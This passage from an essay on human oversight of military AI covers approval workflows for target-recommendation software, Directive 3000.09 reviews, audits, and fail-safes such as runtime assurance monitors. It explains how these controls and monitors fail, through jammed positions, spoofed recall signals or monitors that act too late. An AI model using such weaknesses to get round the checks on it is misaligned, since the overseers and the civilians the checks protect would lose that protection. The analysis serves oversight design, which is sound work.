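Designers have also published general templates, called team design patterns, which set out who does each part of a task and when the roles change. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) at the Dutch research organisation TNO describe ten for military use in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*. They define a moral decision as one that affects human values, including privacy and safety as well as life. They say people should make all such decisions, although a machine may carry out a decision a person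 has already made.

The main example is a surveillance drone that may come across civilians while flying low. Flying lower gives a better view but intrudes more on people's privacy.

| Pattern | Who settles the moral question | When control passes to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Human takeover | The person watching the drone | When she notices civilians |
| Rules set in advance | One or more people, before the flight | It does not, because the drone follows their rule |
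| Rules plus a final decision | People before the flight, and a person again at the end | Just before the decision takes effect |
| Machine alert | A person | When the drone recognises that civilians raise a moral question |
| Artificial moral agent | The drone, using a computer model of human values | It does not |

If a team relies on a person to notice a problem and take over from the drone, it fails when that person misses the civilians. If it relies on the drone to alert a person, it fails when the drone doesn't detect them. Setting rules in advance gives people more time to think, but requires them to predict the situation. Van Diggelen and colleagues usually favour making as many moral decisions as possible beforehand, while leaving room for last-minute changes. They note that the technology for artificial moral agents is in its infancy.

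A handover also needs time. *Teaming up with information agents* (2021), which applies such patterns to intelligence collection, puts a separate handover phase between automatic and manual control and has the person monitor the machine even while it works alone. If an operator needs 20 seconds to understand the scene and the drone flies at 20 metres per second, the alert must come at least 400 metres before the decision point, or she will be responsible without having a real chance to act.

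The line between making a moral decision and carrying one out is hard to draw. Van Diggelen and colleagues think a guided torpedo merely carries out the decision of the people who fired it. They are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's sound, or an uncrewed vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. They also say that a machine must not autonomously influence the outcome of a moral decision. They can't mean this quite literally, because another of their patterns has software help a person by analysing courses of action and estimating collateral damage. A literal reading would also forbid target-recommendation software, because its labels influence what officers approve.

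There is little evidence on how well the patterns work. Eight soldiers tried a virtual search-and-rescue mission with unarmed robot dogs, but without an assigned pattern. They said they felt less in control when they lost track of what an out-of-sight robot was doing, and some did not want to exercise control by approving many of its actions. The hospital simulation compared patterns, but with seven people who all tried them in the same order. They disliked watching software make every decision without being able to overrule it, and they made little use of its explanations under time pressure.

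### One recommendation through two workflows

Suppose the program recommends striking the truck behind the farmhouse, but the truck is delivering bread. The table shows what happens to the recommendation with a plain approval screen and with a hypothetical workflow that combines several of these designs.

| Step | Plain approval screen | Redesigned workflow |
|---|---|---|
| The case arrives | The officer sees a map pin, "launcher, 91%" and a civilian estimate below the limit | She sees the past hour of footage and a map, with no label or score |
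| First judgement | She reads the label | She records "launcher", "harmless" or "cannot tell", counts the people nearby and gives a reason |
| The program's answer | It is already on the screen | She sees what each source suggests: a 91% image match, no supporting radio signal, and a building record 14 months old |
| Criticism | There is none | She checks two objections: the truck stopped at a bakery at 06:10, and nobody has verified the farmhouse since last year |
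| Disagreement or doubt | She may press "reject" | She passes the case to a second officer, who studies a new drone pass and a public map without seeing her answer |
| Decision | She presses "approve" | If both officers support a strike, she tells the commander what the target is and what would call off the attack, and the commander decides |
| Afterwards | The log shows her approval | The log shows both officers' answers, the program's answer and any later evidence about the truck |

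The split between sources follows an idea in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment whose interface showed separate AI evaluations based on photographs and on written specifications. A single score of 91% would hide that only one source supports the label. The officer's report to the commander draws on the back brief, an army practice that Madison and colleagues describe, in which subordinates explain how they will carry out a mission and manage its risks. Explaining what would call off the attack requires an understanding of the target that pressing "approve" does not.

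With the redesigned workflow, the officer has a good chance of noticing the bakery stop or the crates. If a tarpaulin hides the cargo throughout, both officers may answer "cannot tell", and nobody will attack. This default protects the bread truck, but it would also protect a real launcher that looked the same.

The army can use the final log to count what *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* calls corrective overrides, where a person rejects wrong advice, and detrimental overrides, where a person rejects correct advice. It could also compare the two workflows by randomly assigning officers to each and planting wrong recommendations.

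The redesigned workflow is much slower. If a full review takes ten minutes of officers' time, the ten hours of reviewing in the earlier example cover 60 recommendations a day. Reviewing all 200 would take more than 33 hours. The headquarters could triple its reviewers, let the program discard the least likely targets, or strike fewer places. If it keeps the same staff and daily total, each review gets only three minutes, and officers will probably start skipping the steps that make them think.

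## How do armed forces build oversight into their organisations?

An officer may have ten minutes for each review or only three, depending on how many reviewers the headquarters has, which software it uses and how many targets it must get through in a day. Other people make those decisions. Institutional oversight means the checks an organisation carries out before, during and after a system's use, beyond those of the individual operator.

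Ben Green (2021), a scholar of technology policy, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that governments should rely mainly on checks of this kind. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect. By promising human oversight, the policies can make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to adopt. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the operator who was supposed to catch the mistake.

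In the truck example, a headquarters might buy a program that is often wrong and reassure its critics that an officer approves every strike. If a strike then destroys a bread truck, the log will record that she pressed "approve". Investigators may never ask whether anyone could have spotted the error in half a minute.

Green proposes that an agency go through two stages before adopting an algorithm. The agency would first have to justify using the algorithm for the decision in question and produce evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

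Green's evidence about human overseers is civilian, and the military results are a little more encouraging. The West Point cadets, for instance, followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did. But reviewers' success varies so much with their skill, their workload and what they see on the screen that an army can't assume any particular success rate. This variation supports Green's demand for evidence, even if he is too pessimistic about what people can do.

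### What would Green's test require of an army?

An army would have to state which decision the software affects, how well staff make that decision without it, and what share of its mistakes reviewers catch. It could measure that share by planting errors. Suppose a headquarters believes its reviewers catch 60% of wrong recommendations. It mixes 50 known errors into a set of 500 recommendations, which takes 25 hours to review at three minutes each. If reviewers catch 30 of the 50, the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 72%. A test ten times as large would narrow the range to between 56% and 64% but take 250 hours.

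Even 250 hours is a small commitment for software that may influence thousands of strikes. However, the result would apply only to the workload tested, so a commander who doubled the number of recommendations would need a new test. Reviewers also concentrate harder when they know they are being tested, so the army would get a more accurate result by planting errors in ordinary work. It would need a separate safeguard to stop any planted target from reaching a weapon.

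Public approval is harder to arrange, because an army that publishes the conditions in which its program fails shows the enemy which decoys to build. Legislators with security clearances could examine the full evidence while the public gets a summary of what the system does, who tested it and whether it passed. Congress already has a weaker arrangement for autonomous weapons. By law the defence secretary must tell its defence committees about changes to the US directive within 30 days, notify Congress of waivers, and report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Legislators therefore mostly learn of decisions after officials have made them, whereas Green wants approval to come first.

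### Eight checks over a weapon's life

The table lists the checks that might apply to a drone that searches an area for rocket launchers and attacks the ones it finds. It also shows what the Department of Defense requires in its 2023 Directive 3000.09.

| Check | What it should establish | Requirement in the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Legal review | Whether anyone could lawfully use the drone as intended | A review of each planned purchase or modification, covering all applicable law |
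| Testing | Whether it can tell launchers from bread trucks when the enemy is trying to fool it | Realistic trials against an adapting enemy, with more tests after changes |
| Senior approval | Whether the armed forces should have it at all | Approval by three officials before formal development and three before fielding |
| Operator certification | Whether crews understand how it fails | The armed services certify that operators are trained |
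| Rules of engagement | Where, when and against what a unit may use it | Use that follows these rules and matches how the weapon was tested and approved |
| Logging | What the drone detected and why it attacked | Technology and data that relevant staff can audit |
| Incident reporting | Who else needs to know about a mistake | Monitoring after fielding, but no procedure for reporting individual incidents |
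| Withdrawal | When to stop using it | The ability to switch it off and reprogram it quickly, but no error rate that triggers withdrawal |

The requirements are most detailed before a weapon enters service and become vaguer afterwards. This is a problem for software because retraining can quickly change its behaviour, and the enemy keeps changing the inputs the software receives.

A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges the states that have joined it to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not ratified the protocol but requires similar legal reviews under its own rules. A lawyer can judge a new type of bullet largely from what it does to a body. The legality of the launcher-hunting drone depends much more on where a commander uses it and how often it mistakes one vehicle for another there, so the lawyer needs the test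 results.

Those results can't rule out rare errors without very many trials. If the drone makes no mistakes in *n* realistic trials, testers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that it attacks the wrong vehicle less than once in 1,000 times. Simulation can provide that many trials, but it may leave out conditions that would cause mistakes in a real village. The directive requires further tests after initial operational testing to check that changes have not weakened critical safety features. It also requires testers to show that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

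Rules of engagement are orders on when soldiers may use force, and commanders can change them much faster than engineers can redesign a weapon. One commander might let the drone search a stretch of desert by itself, while another might require a person to approve each target near a town. But the directive requires commanders to use a weapon only in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval.

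### Who approves what in Washington?

The directive's central requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive does not define "appropriate". An American white paper of August 2018 called the word flexible, because the right level can differ between weapons, places and even functions of the same weapon. A person might exercise judgement by approving each shot, or by deciding where and when to release a weapon that then selects its own targets.

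*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (NOTUS) quotes an official as saying that under the Pentagon's directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". This is misleading if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, because the directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator. When the Pentagon issued the directive, Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system and was "not a major policy change".

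The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both senior reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the review before development, and the under secretary for acquisition in the review before fielding. Before development they must verify, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgement, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and keeps attacks within a set time and area. Before fielding they must verify that testers have demonstrated enough of this in practice, that operators can understand the controls, and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

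Many weapons avoid these reviews, as the examples below show.

| System | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Drone that finds and attacks launchers by itself | Required |
| Drone that attacks only the truck an operator has marked | Not required |
| Supervised gun that defends a crewed ship from missiles | Not required |
| Supervised gun that defends an uncrewed boat from drones | Not required |
| Program that recommends trucks as targets, separate from any weapon | Outside the directive |

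The exemptions for defensive guns are reasonable, since these weapons attack only equipment and often must fire immediately. The exemption for the drone that attacks a marked truck depends on the weapon's intended use as well as its technology, so it may cover Anduril's Altius even though that drone can reportedly work alone. To close this gap, the directive requires senior review of weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and it bars commanders from using or modifying an exempt weapon in a way that falls outside its exemption without approval. Enforcing these rules at the front requires records of which mode crews used.

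If there is an urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the senior reviews. The waiver clause covers only those reviews and their approval requirements. The directive's rules on testing and legal review are in other sections, so they seem to apply even to a weapon with a waiver.

It is unclear how often the reviews have taken place. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report by the US Congressional Research Service, which knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review created in 2012. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official refused to comment on individual systems. The Pentagon may have had few weapons that needed review, or may have kept the reviews secret. Either way, outsiders could not tell whether the process had ever stopped a dangerous weapon.

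Human Rights Watch considers the 2023 directive inadequate to address the ethical and legal risks. Experts interviewed for Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) expected the directive's flowchart and new working group to help programmes navigate an obscure process, and noted that the policy added no major restrictions. A process that developers understand also helps oversight, because they have less reason to avoid it. But its value depends on whether reviewers are willing to refuse approval, and there are no public figures on how often they do.

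### Software that finds targets but fires nothing

The last row of the table matters most for the wartime cases. Planners used Maven to help plan the strike that hit the school in Minab, but Maven is decision-support software, so the directive's reviews probably did not apply to it. A review of the Tomahawk missile would not have helped either, because the error was in a database used in the planning, and the missile seems to have gone where planners sent it.

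Users of such software must still follow the law of war, and departmental policies cover cybersecurity and software development. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Software teams that use AI must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. An equivalent rule for targeting would require staff to record which model and version proposed a target and how old the model's data were, but the September instruction governs only how people write software.

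A useful review of a targeting program would have to cover the databases, the staff and the expected number of targets. It would also have to be repeated, because a headquarters can go from using a program for 20 targets a day to using it for 1,000 without changing any code. The directive requires a new senior review when an autonomous weapon's mission or targets change enough. The same rule would extend naturally to decision-support software, with daily target volume added to the list of triggers.

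### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered annual reviews of the directive after that. The updated directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. It must also fit the memorandum's broader policy, which calls for faster adoption and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for rigorous testing and systems that people can control. The memorandum does not specify which of the directive's safeguards should stay.

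The Pentagon does not seem to have published an updated directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the deadline, or it may have issued the directive without publishing it. If it did issue one, the defence committees in Congress should have received notice within 30 days. Until an updated version is public, nobody outside the government can establish what has changed, and the 2023 version is the latest available.

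A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping that the ally would expel American forces. He asked six questions, which covered targeting software as well as weapons, and requested answers by 26 June. About a week after sending the letter, he told NOTUS that he had heard nothing. Horowitz, who had overseen the 2023 update, was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons, but he suggested that Congress could write the central role of human judgement into law.

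The memorandum could affect decision-support software more than the directive does. It ordered a separate policy for governing AI in national security systems, also within 90 days, and standard methods for testing such AI within 120 days. It rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on the subject and the accompanying guidance. The strength of the new rules will depend on documents that may be partly secret, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

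Accountability stays with commanders and the heads of agencies. In an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz contrast this with oversight by external regulators. Commanders have the authority to stop a system at once, which few regulators could do in wartime. But they also want the targets the system provides, and their superiors may judge them by how many they strike. This is why Green wants someone outside the agency to approve its case.

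Another clause requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It would be dangerous if a supplier could switch off a system during a battle. However, the rule also means that a company that discovers a serious fault in its model will have to persuade the government to act. The armed forces therefore need a channel for suppliers to report faults, and an official with the authority to suspend the software the same day.

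### Britain's wider rulebook

The nearest British equivalent is Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a set of internal rules that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI across the ministry, including planning assistants and target-recommendation tools, even if they are not part of a weapon. It applies the ministry's ethical principles for AI throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in the main defence organisations.

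The American directive is more specific about autonomous weapons. It identifies the officials who must approve one and lists what they must verify, which makes it clearer who approved a particular weapon. The British approach would probably have been more relevant to software like Maven. A country could combine the two by applying broad rules to all military AI and also requiring senior approval for any system that strongly influences the use of force, whether or not it fires weapons itself.

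Neither document shows how well people follow it. Britain does not seem to have published an audit of individual AI projects under JSP 936, but the United States has opened a few projects to auditors.

### What auditors found at the Pentagon

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) published its review of military AI projects on 14 October 2026. It surveyed one official from each of ten projects, out of more than 300 at the Pentagon. Some of the systems identify targets, process surveillance or help with tactical decisions. According to NPR, the American public radio network, the auditors compared the projects with six tenets for responsible AI that the Pentagon set out in a 2021 memo.

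Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, but four of the ten officials told the GAO that their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. The misaligned requirements seem more serious, because developers build what the requirements specify, so an omission there can persist through every later stage. Six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, which is partly good news because their teams have a chance to reduce those risks.

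Ten projects are too few to represent all 300. Even if the GAO had chosen them at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share from about 12% to 74%. Some projects were also at an early stage and may improve. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets come from a memo, which is weaker than a departmental instruction, so a team that ignores them may not have broken a binding rule.

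The Pentagon has very few people to help such teams. Its responsible-AI division was allowed in 2023 to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February 2026, and the GAO expected little improvement. If those three people each spent 200 days a year solely on helping the 300 projects, each project would get two days of attention. Filling all ten posts would raise this to almost seven days, which is still little for a system that chooses targets.

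The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the staff shortage and clarify the duties and meeting schedule of the office that oversees responsible AI. The Pentagon agreed, but had done neither by 22 October. The GAO reports to Congress, so its audit is a small example of the outside scrutiny Green has in mind. However, the audit came long after the projects began and can only recommend changes.

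### Responsible-AI officers and shared incident reports

Georgetown University's CSET has proposed placing responsible-AI officers in military units. These officers could notice when a headquarters halves its review time or a new camera causes software errors, which a central office that writes standards can't see. They might run tests with planted errors, read the logs, explain the software's limits to new staff and report problems to its developers.

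A responsible-AI officer's usefulness would depend on whom she answers to. If the commander who wants more targets also writes her performance report, she has a reason to keep quiet. Military lawyers face a similar tension, and one remedy is to have the officer also report to specialists outside the unit. She would need the authority to suspend the software, or at least to make the commander record a reason for continuing. Her post would also need protection from cuts like those to Centcom's civilian-harm team. There seems to be no published trial of such officers, so an army might assign them to a few units first and compare those units with others that use the same software.

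These officers would achieve much more if they shared what they learned. Suppose a fault makes a program misidentify a vehicle once in every 500 uses, and each of ten units uses the program 100 times a month. A single unit will see the mistake about once every five months and may dismiss it as bad luck. The ten units together will see it about twice a month, and someone who reads all the reports should soon recognise a pattern.

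In the Minab case, an analyst's note about changes at the site never reached the main targeting database. A reporting system therefore has to send warnings to whoever can correct the record and to everyone using it. It should also collect mistakes that people caught in time, which are far more common than disasters if reviewers are doing their job. Soldiers will report these mistakes more readily if they don't expect punishment.

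According to NOTUS, the US Senate's June 2026 draft of the annual defence bill would have required the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with legislators. It would also have banned planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but, like the directive, it did not explain what those levels are. As NOTUS describes it, the reporting duty concerned autonomous weapons, so it might not have covered a wrong recommendation from a separate targeting program.

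### A new command for autonomous weapons

Responsibility for American drones and robots is moving to new organisations. Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems, answering directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced a larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command that would bring the armed forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

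*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that planners intend to nominate a commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not come. The approved mission is to build and sustain affordable unmanned systems rapidly, and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost the enemy more than the weapons used. The mission statement does not mention testing, civilian harm or human judgement. A short statement need not list every duty, but it indicates what the command's leaders will have to show progress on.

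A single drone command could make oversight easier by certifying all operators to one standard, collecting incident reports from every unit and grounding a faulty model everywhere on the same day. At present, news of a fault that the army discovers may take time to reach the marines.

The new command could end up judging its own weapons. Hegseth wants it to have "service-like authorities", meaning some of the army's or navy's powers to buy equipment and develop forces. The 2023 directive gives the armed services and Special Operations Command the main duties for designing and testing autonomous weapons, arranging legal reviews and certifying operators. If the new command takes over these duties, the same organisation could design a weapon, test it, train its crews and benefit from declaring it ready. The services already face this conflict of interest, but it matters more for a command created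 to field such weapons quickly. Senior reviews by outside officials are one of the main protections against it, so the updated directive and any law creating the command will need to specify who can reject its weapons. On a related point, Gallego asked whether an existing body, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, had staff dedicated to analysing civilian harm.

### Does review cost too much time?

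In a January 2026 speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth answered calls for caution by arguing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment". He has a point about some weapons. For example, soldiers may die in a drone attack while a gun that could have stopped it is still awaiting approval. Senator Mike Rounds raised another difficulty, telling NOTUS that a policy on AI may be out of date within six months.

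Suppose a counter-drone gun would save one life every ten days. During a 30-day review, three people would die whom the gun would have saved. If the review has a 10% chance of finding a fault that would kill 40 people, it would save four lives on average, so it is worth doing. These invented figures help to distinguish two ways of going faster.

| Review | Lives lost to delay | Lives saved by finding faults |
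|---|---|---|
| 30 days, of which 20 are spent waiting for someone to start | 3 | 4 |
| 10 days, same examination | 1 | 4 |
| 10 days, weaker examination with a 2% chance of finding the fault | 1 | 0.8 |

Cutting the waiting time raises the margin from one life to three. Cutting the examination as well makes the review worse than having no review, because it still causes delay but hardly ever finds anything.

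The Pentagon's recent guidance on counter-drone weapons mostly aims to reduce delays and duplication. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the official announcement. Lawyers should generally finish a review within ten days of getting the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If an official has not acted within 30 days, the case goes to the defence secretary's office. Hegseth issued a corrected version of the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

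These are sensible changes for weapons that shoot down drones, if ten days is long enough for difficult cases and somebody checks whether a change is material. Reusing test data is riskier for AI than for a conventional gun, because a recognition program that worked at a desert base may fail over a city even with the same configuration.

The case for speed is also weaker for a program that proposes buildings to bomb. An extra month of peacetime testing causes no deaths unless a war starts during that month. An army can prepare for that possibility by testing before a crisis and granting approvals that expire. The counter-drone guidance allows interim and time-limited approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. A unit can then use the system while testers collect more evidence, which someone must review when the approval expires.

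One part of the guidance could weaken reviews. An official who refuses permission to use a counter-drone system must document the reasons and send them to a joint task force, but the announcement mentions no such duty for an official who grants it. A busy official who is unsure will therefore find it easier to approve. Requiring a short written reason for either decision would take only a few minutes, and a later inquiry could use it to see what the official knew.

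## Which fail-safe controls exist, and when do they fail?

A weapon that has passed every review can still go wrong in use. A fail-safe control puts the system into a less dangerous state when that happens. For the drone that searches an area for rocket launchers, a commander can set limits before launch and recall the drone in flight. Engineers can decide in advance what it does if the radio link fails, and design it to become harmless if it finds nothing to attack.

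### From launch to the end of the flight

The commander can limit the drone's search area, search time, target types and number of attacks. Suppose an area of 100 km² contains 200 harmless trucks, and the drone mistakes one in 100 of them for a launcher. If it inspects them all, it will make two mistakes on average. If the commander confines it to 5 km², it will meet about ten trucks, and the chance that it makes any mistake is roughly one in ten. A limit on the number of attacks matters most when many drones run the same software. If 20 drones share a fault and the commander allows only two attacks in total before someone studies the footage, the fault can cause at most two wrong strikes before then.

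These limits depend on different equipment. A clock enforces the time limit and a counter enforces the limit on the number of attacks, so both still work when the drone misidentifies a truck. The limit on target types relies on the recognition software, so it gives no protection if that software labels a bread truck as a launcher. The area limit relies on the drone's position, and an enemy can jam or fake the satellite signals that provide it. Of the two limits the US directive calls for, time and area, the time limit is therefore harder to defeat.

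After launch, an operator can call off the attack only if the link works, enough time remains and the weapon has somewhere harmless to go. Suppose a drone is flying at a truck at 40 metres per second. The video reaches the operator three seconds late, she takes two seconds to react, and the drone needs one second to turn away. The drone flies 240 metres in that time. If a child runs up to the truck when the drone is closer than that, the operator can't call off the attack in time.

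An enemy might also imitate a recall signal. American nuclear missiles carry a self-destruct mechanism on test flights, but the missiles on alert have none, so nobody can stop one after launch. A common explanation is that an enemy who learned to send the self-destruct signal could disarm the whole force.

If a drone loses its link to its operators, it can circle while it tries to reconnect, fly home, land or carry on with the attack. The planned response can fail too. In August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, during a test flight from Maryland. A software fault stopped it from returning to base as planned, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. Carrying on with an attack is easiest to defend when a person has already confirmed a fixed target, such as an ammunition depot, and much harder when the drone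 still has to find its target.

Treaties require some weapons to become harmless if they never hit a target. Under the 1907 Hague Convention on sea mines, an unanchored mine must become harmless within an hour after the people who laid it lose control of it, and a torpedo must become harmless if it misses. Under a 1996 protocol, at least 90% of anti-personnel landmines scattered by aircraft or artillery must destroy themselves within 30 days, and a backup must ensure that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The backup is typically a battery that runs down, which disables the mine even if its other mechanisms have failed, but someone must still clear the explosive.

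### The safe state depends on the task

Switching off is safe for a mine but could doom a ship under attack.

| System | What goes wrong | Less dangerous response | Risk of a different response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance drone | It loses its link | Circle, then fly home | Landing at once could give it to the enemy |
| Armed drone still searching | It loses its link | Stop searching and come down in an empty area | Flying home could bring a live warhead to its crew |
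| Ship's gun, missiles approaching | Its radar data becomes unreliable | Keep firing under tighter limits, or hand over to another gun | Switching off could sink the ship |
| Ship's gun, no attack but friendly aircraft nearby | Its radar data becomes unreliable | Hold fire | Automatic fire could kill a pilot |
| Target-recommendation program | It loses access to recent images | Show no recommendations and explain why | Old recommendations could look current |

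The gun has no single mode that is safe in every situation, so its crew must choose the right mode for the situation and understand what that mode does. The Patriot missile crew that shot down a US Navy aircraft in 2003 did not do this.

Switching off decision-support software can also be dangerous if staff have lost the skill to check targets by hand and the headquarters keeps ordering strikes at the same pace. Commanders would have to order fewer strikes or have staff regularly practise without the software.

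### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance, which lets a complex controller operate freely until it is about to break a safety limit, works in four steps:

1. The complex controller, which may be an AI program or a human pilot, proposes an action, such as continuing a dive.
2. A monitor calculates whether a simple backup could still bring the aircraft to safety after that action.
3. If it could, the switching rule lets the action through. If not, the rule gives control to the backup.
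4. The backup performs a manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance, and returns control when the danger has passed.

The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but its brakes can't save it. For a diving aircraft, a simplified monitor could calculate

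spare height = height − (sink rate × time to roll level) − sink rate² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 200 metres per second. It takes one second to roll its wings level, and then its descent slows by 40 metres per second each second. It loses 200 metres during the roll and 500 while pulling up, so the backup must take over before the aircraft falls below 700 metres. At half the sink rate, the aircraft would need 225 metres to recover.

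Engineers must verify the monitor, the switching rule and the backup, but they do not have to repeat that work whenever someone retrains the complex controller. This makes the method attractive for AI, which is hard to verify and changes often. However, the guarantee depends on an accurate model of the aircraft. If damage halved the deceleration in the example, the aircraft would need 1,200 metres, and a monitor still set for 700 would act too late. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for cyberattack. They advise against it where a simple controller could do the whole job.

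A sudden switch to the backup can spoil a manoeuvre that needed only a small correction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a system called Guardrails that blends the two sets of commands instead:

command flown = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft nears a limit, λ rises towards 1. Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights, with limits on altitude, g-force and where the aircraft could fly. The pilot deliberately tried to break the limits, but Guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. A system that failed one time in five would still have about a 4% chance of passing 14 independent tests, so the mathematical proof behind Guardrails is much of the reason to trust it.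 Engineers could use the same kind of area limit to keep an armed drone inside a commander's search boundary.

### The F-16 that pulls up by itself

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

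Auto GCAS is a form of runtime assurance in which the pilot is the complex controller. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow during a recovery and compares this with a digital terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system performs its one fixed manoeuvre.

The system's developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and it stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. One pilot said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off, leaving them unprotected. To find out when the system should intervene, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground and pull out when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the developers judged that pilots would accept an automatic recovery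 that began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example above, the system would have to act between 1,000 and 700 metres.

The Air Force began fitting Auto GCAS to F-16s in September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped develop the system. Neither count is dated, and neither covers needless pull-ups or cases where the system failed to act. Still, the claimed saves are easier to check than most claims about military automation, because flight data can show where an aircraft was heading when the system took over. The laboratory also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, and that such crashes account for 75% of F-16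 deaths. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

One such failure happened in May 2023, when an F-16 lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds after taking off in South Korea. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024), within 30 seconds the pilot lost his navigation system, the horizon lines on his main display, his communications and Auto GCAS. His backup horizon display was also wrong, and cloud hid the ground. He ejected at 710 feet and survived.

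Auto GCAS is designed not to act when a system it relies on has failed, because a recovery based on a false horizon could fly the aircraft into the ground. This rule can remove the automatic protection at the same time as the pilot's instruments fail. Another F-16 crashed off South Korea that December after its navigation system and the backup both failed, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024) reports.

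### Why is a lawful target harder to specify?

Auto GCAS works because everyone agrees that the aircraft should stay above the ground, instruments can measure its height, and its path is predictable from physics. To build a similar monitor for targeting, engineers would need a formula that gives a positive number for lawful attacks and a negative number for unlawful ones. No sensor directly measures whether a truck is a military objective, which may depend on what it carries, who is using it and what they intend to do next. Proportionality also has no fixed threshold for a monitor to check.

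A monitor that could answer these questions would have to be about as complex as the targeting program it supervised. It would then be just as hard to verify, and runtime assurance would lose its main advantage. The rule-based fallback that Feldman and colleagues propose has the same problem because it can withdraw a weapon that behaves abnormally but cannot establish that a target is lawful.

Engineers can still write rules about things a weapon can measure. For example, a monitor could block any attack within 300 metres of a listed school or hospital. But such a rule depends on the list being accurate. A monitor that used the same database as the planners of the Minab strike would have allowed the strike, while one with a separate, current map might have blocked it.

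### Always and never

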